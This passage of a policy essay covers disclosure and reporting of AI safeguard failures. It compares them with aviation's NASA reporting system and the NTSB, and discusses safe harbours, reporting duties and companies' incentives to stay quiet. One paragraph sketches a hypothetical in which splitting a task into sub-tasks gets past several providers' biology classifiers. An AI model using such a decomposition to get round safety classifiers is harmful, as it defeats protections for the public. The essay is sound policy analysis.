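In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Reporting practices for AI are less settled. A researcher may not know whom to tell, and testing a safeguard can break the company's terms of use and get the researcher banned or sued.

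*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules for testing. Providers would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws and would promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The third change matters most for misuse because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the rest exposed.

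Suppose a researcher finds that splitting a task into a certain kind of sub-task gets past four providers' biology classifiers. Under this proposal, one report would reach all four, and each could search its stored traffic for the technique without waiting for a published paper. Fixing the weakness might still take months, because a classifier trained to recognise one version of a jailbreak may miss the next, whereas a software company can often just correct a faulty line of code. Publishing after a fixed period, whether or not the companies have a fix, may therefore give attackers a working method, but waiting for a complete fix would let companies delay publication indefinitely.

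Legal protection for researchers could also be abused, because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be testing it. The rules should exclude work that harms real people, and require researchers to stop once they have shown the flaw and report it promptly. Such rules would protect someone who gets one forbidden answer and reports it the same day, but would not have protected the hacker who collected bug bounties from companies while extorting them.

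### What aviation does

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a reporting programme the following year. But pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone them for details, and they remove the names before adding the report to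 a database that anyone can search.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it within ten days. This limited immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it. NASA uses the reports to send alerts about specific hazards, such as a confusing chart. It is much harder to show that the system prevents accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but training, engines and cockpit warning systems have also improved, and there was no comparable country without a reporting system to compare with. The number of reports is also not a reliable measure of how common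 a problem is, because many people never report, which is true in hospitals too.

Keeping the reports separate from the regulator is probably the easiest part to copy. A neutral body could take confidential accounts from reviewers and investigators at AI companies, remove the names and send warnings to every provider. A reviewer who closed a flag too quickly might describe the error to such a body but not to a manager. The body could also collect reports of near misses, which current laws mostly ignore.

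Immunity is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. Pilots want to protect their licences, and the FAA can offer that protection because it issues them. An AI company mainly fears lawsuits and bad publicity, which no regulator can simply waive. Misuse is also often a crime, so the exclusion of crimes would need rewriting to let immunity cover the provider's honest mistake without covering the user's crime.

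Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but so few companies make leading models that readers will guess which one a report is about if it mentions an unusual safeguard. Publishing the reports is also riskier than in aviation, where it is fairly harmless because pilots don't want to crash. A detailed account of how someone got past a classifier could help the next person do it. The neutral body would have to send different versions to companies and to the public, and wait to publish some details until companies had dealt with the weakness.

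### Why a company might prefer not to know

All the reporting deadlines described above depend on what the company knows. California's runs from when the company discovers the incident, and the EU's from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's is slightly stricter, because the 72 hours can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. But a company that doesn't look for incidents may never learn enough to start any of these deadlines. Only the European code requires its signatories to watch for incidents, and it doesn't require them to sample conversations that no detector flagged.

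Screening conversations for danger can also increase a company's liability. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* describes this as a paradox of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Once a company uses software and staff to pick out dangerous conversations, a court may treat it as being in control of the danger, and it could then bear a heavier responsibility than a company that never screened them. Telling the police is also legally risky. In Korea, a company that hands over a user's conversation may have to show that someone's life or physical safety was in urgent danger, so it could face a privacy claim for reporting the user or a negligence claim for staying silent.

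A company could still be held liable for misuse it didn't know about. The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts, and that claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI monitored anyone. A court might also decide that a company with hundreds of millions of users should have looked for misuse. Providers already monitor their services extensively, so the risk of liability hasn't stopped them. It may affect less visible choices, such as whether to commission a study of what the detectors miss, but there seems to be no direct evidence of this.

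Even a company that looks for misses has reasons not to report them. A frank report can invite lawsuits, help attackers, and make an honest company look worse than its rivals. A provider that publishes 44 cases may get bad press for them, even though a rival that publishes nothing may have missed far more.

Modest fines may not be enough to make companies report a miss, as some invented figures show. Suppose that reporting a miss would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the miss comes out anyway, which would cost $40 million because the concealment looks bad, plus a $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is therefore $4.1 million, about a fifth of the cost of reporting.

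| | Chance of exposure | Fine | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $1 million | $4.1 million | $20 million |
| Larger fine | 10% | $3 million | $4.3 million | $20 million |
| Exposure more likely | 50% | $1 million | $20.5 million | $20 million |

New York's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Raising the fine from $1 million to $3 million barely affects the company's decision here, but making exposure more likely reverses it. At a 10% chance of exposure, a fine would have to exceed $160 million to reverse it. The EU could fine a very large company that much, since the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But fines can matter only if the law requires a report, and it doesn't for most of the misses in the earlier table.

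### Duties, protections and outside investigators

A duty to report misses puts honest companies at less of a disadvantage, because their competitors have to report too. It also gives safety teams a reason to disclose when executives would rather keep quiet. But a broad duty could lead companies to send regulators thousands of trivial reports, or pay lawyers to explain why each case didn't qualify. Small providers would find this hardest. A regulator could avoid most of the paperwork by asking for prompt individual reports only on serious cases, including dangerous misses that happened to cause no harm, and asking for yearly statistics on common fraud.

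The duty to report misses would also have to require some searching for them. Otherwise a provider could report fewer incidents by employing fewer investigators. Requiring providers to review a random sample of unflagged conversations would make it harder for them to remain deliberately ignorant, but it would also intrude more on users' privacy.

A safe harbour, which protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions, could make them less afraid to report a miss. The Commission has taken a small step in this direction. In November 2025 it published a reporting template (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*), and a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm doubts whether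 this will hold in practice. Even if it does, a plaintiff can still use a report to work out which documents to ask for.

A stronger version would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying messages, flags and decisions available as evidence. Victims could still sue over what happened, and the company could write an honest analysis without worrying that it would be used against them in court. The protection should lapse if the company reported late or hid something. Companies might label embarrassing documents as part of the safety report to keep them secret, so a judge or regulator would need to be able to check that the label is accurate.

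The worst cases need an investigator from outside the company, because the people who made the decision may also control the records. American aviation has one, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence. It looks for causes and doesn't punish anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions out of damages suits. A similar body for AI could have established who decided against a referral before Tumbler Ridge without waiting for the lawsuits. If the allegations against OpenAI's executives are false, such an investigation would also have helped the company.

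The AI Office already has some power to ask questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. But companies may be more guarded with a regulator that can fine them than with a neutral investigator, as pilots were with the FAA.

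Either kind of investigator would need the evidence to still exist when the investigation began. The European code makes companies keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but this doesn't recover conversations they deleted before they knew about the incident. 정 recommends that companies also decide in advance who can approve a referral and on what grounds, and keep the reasons for each decision in a form nobody can change later. A company could keep these records for years even if it deletes the chats after 30 days.
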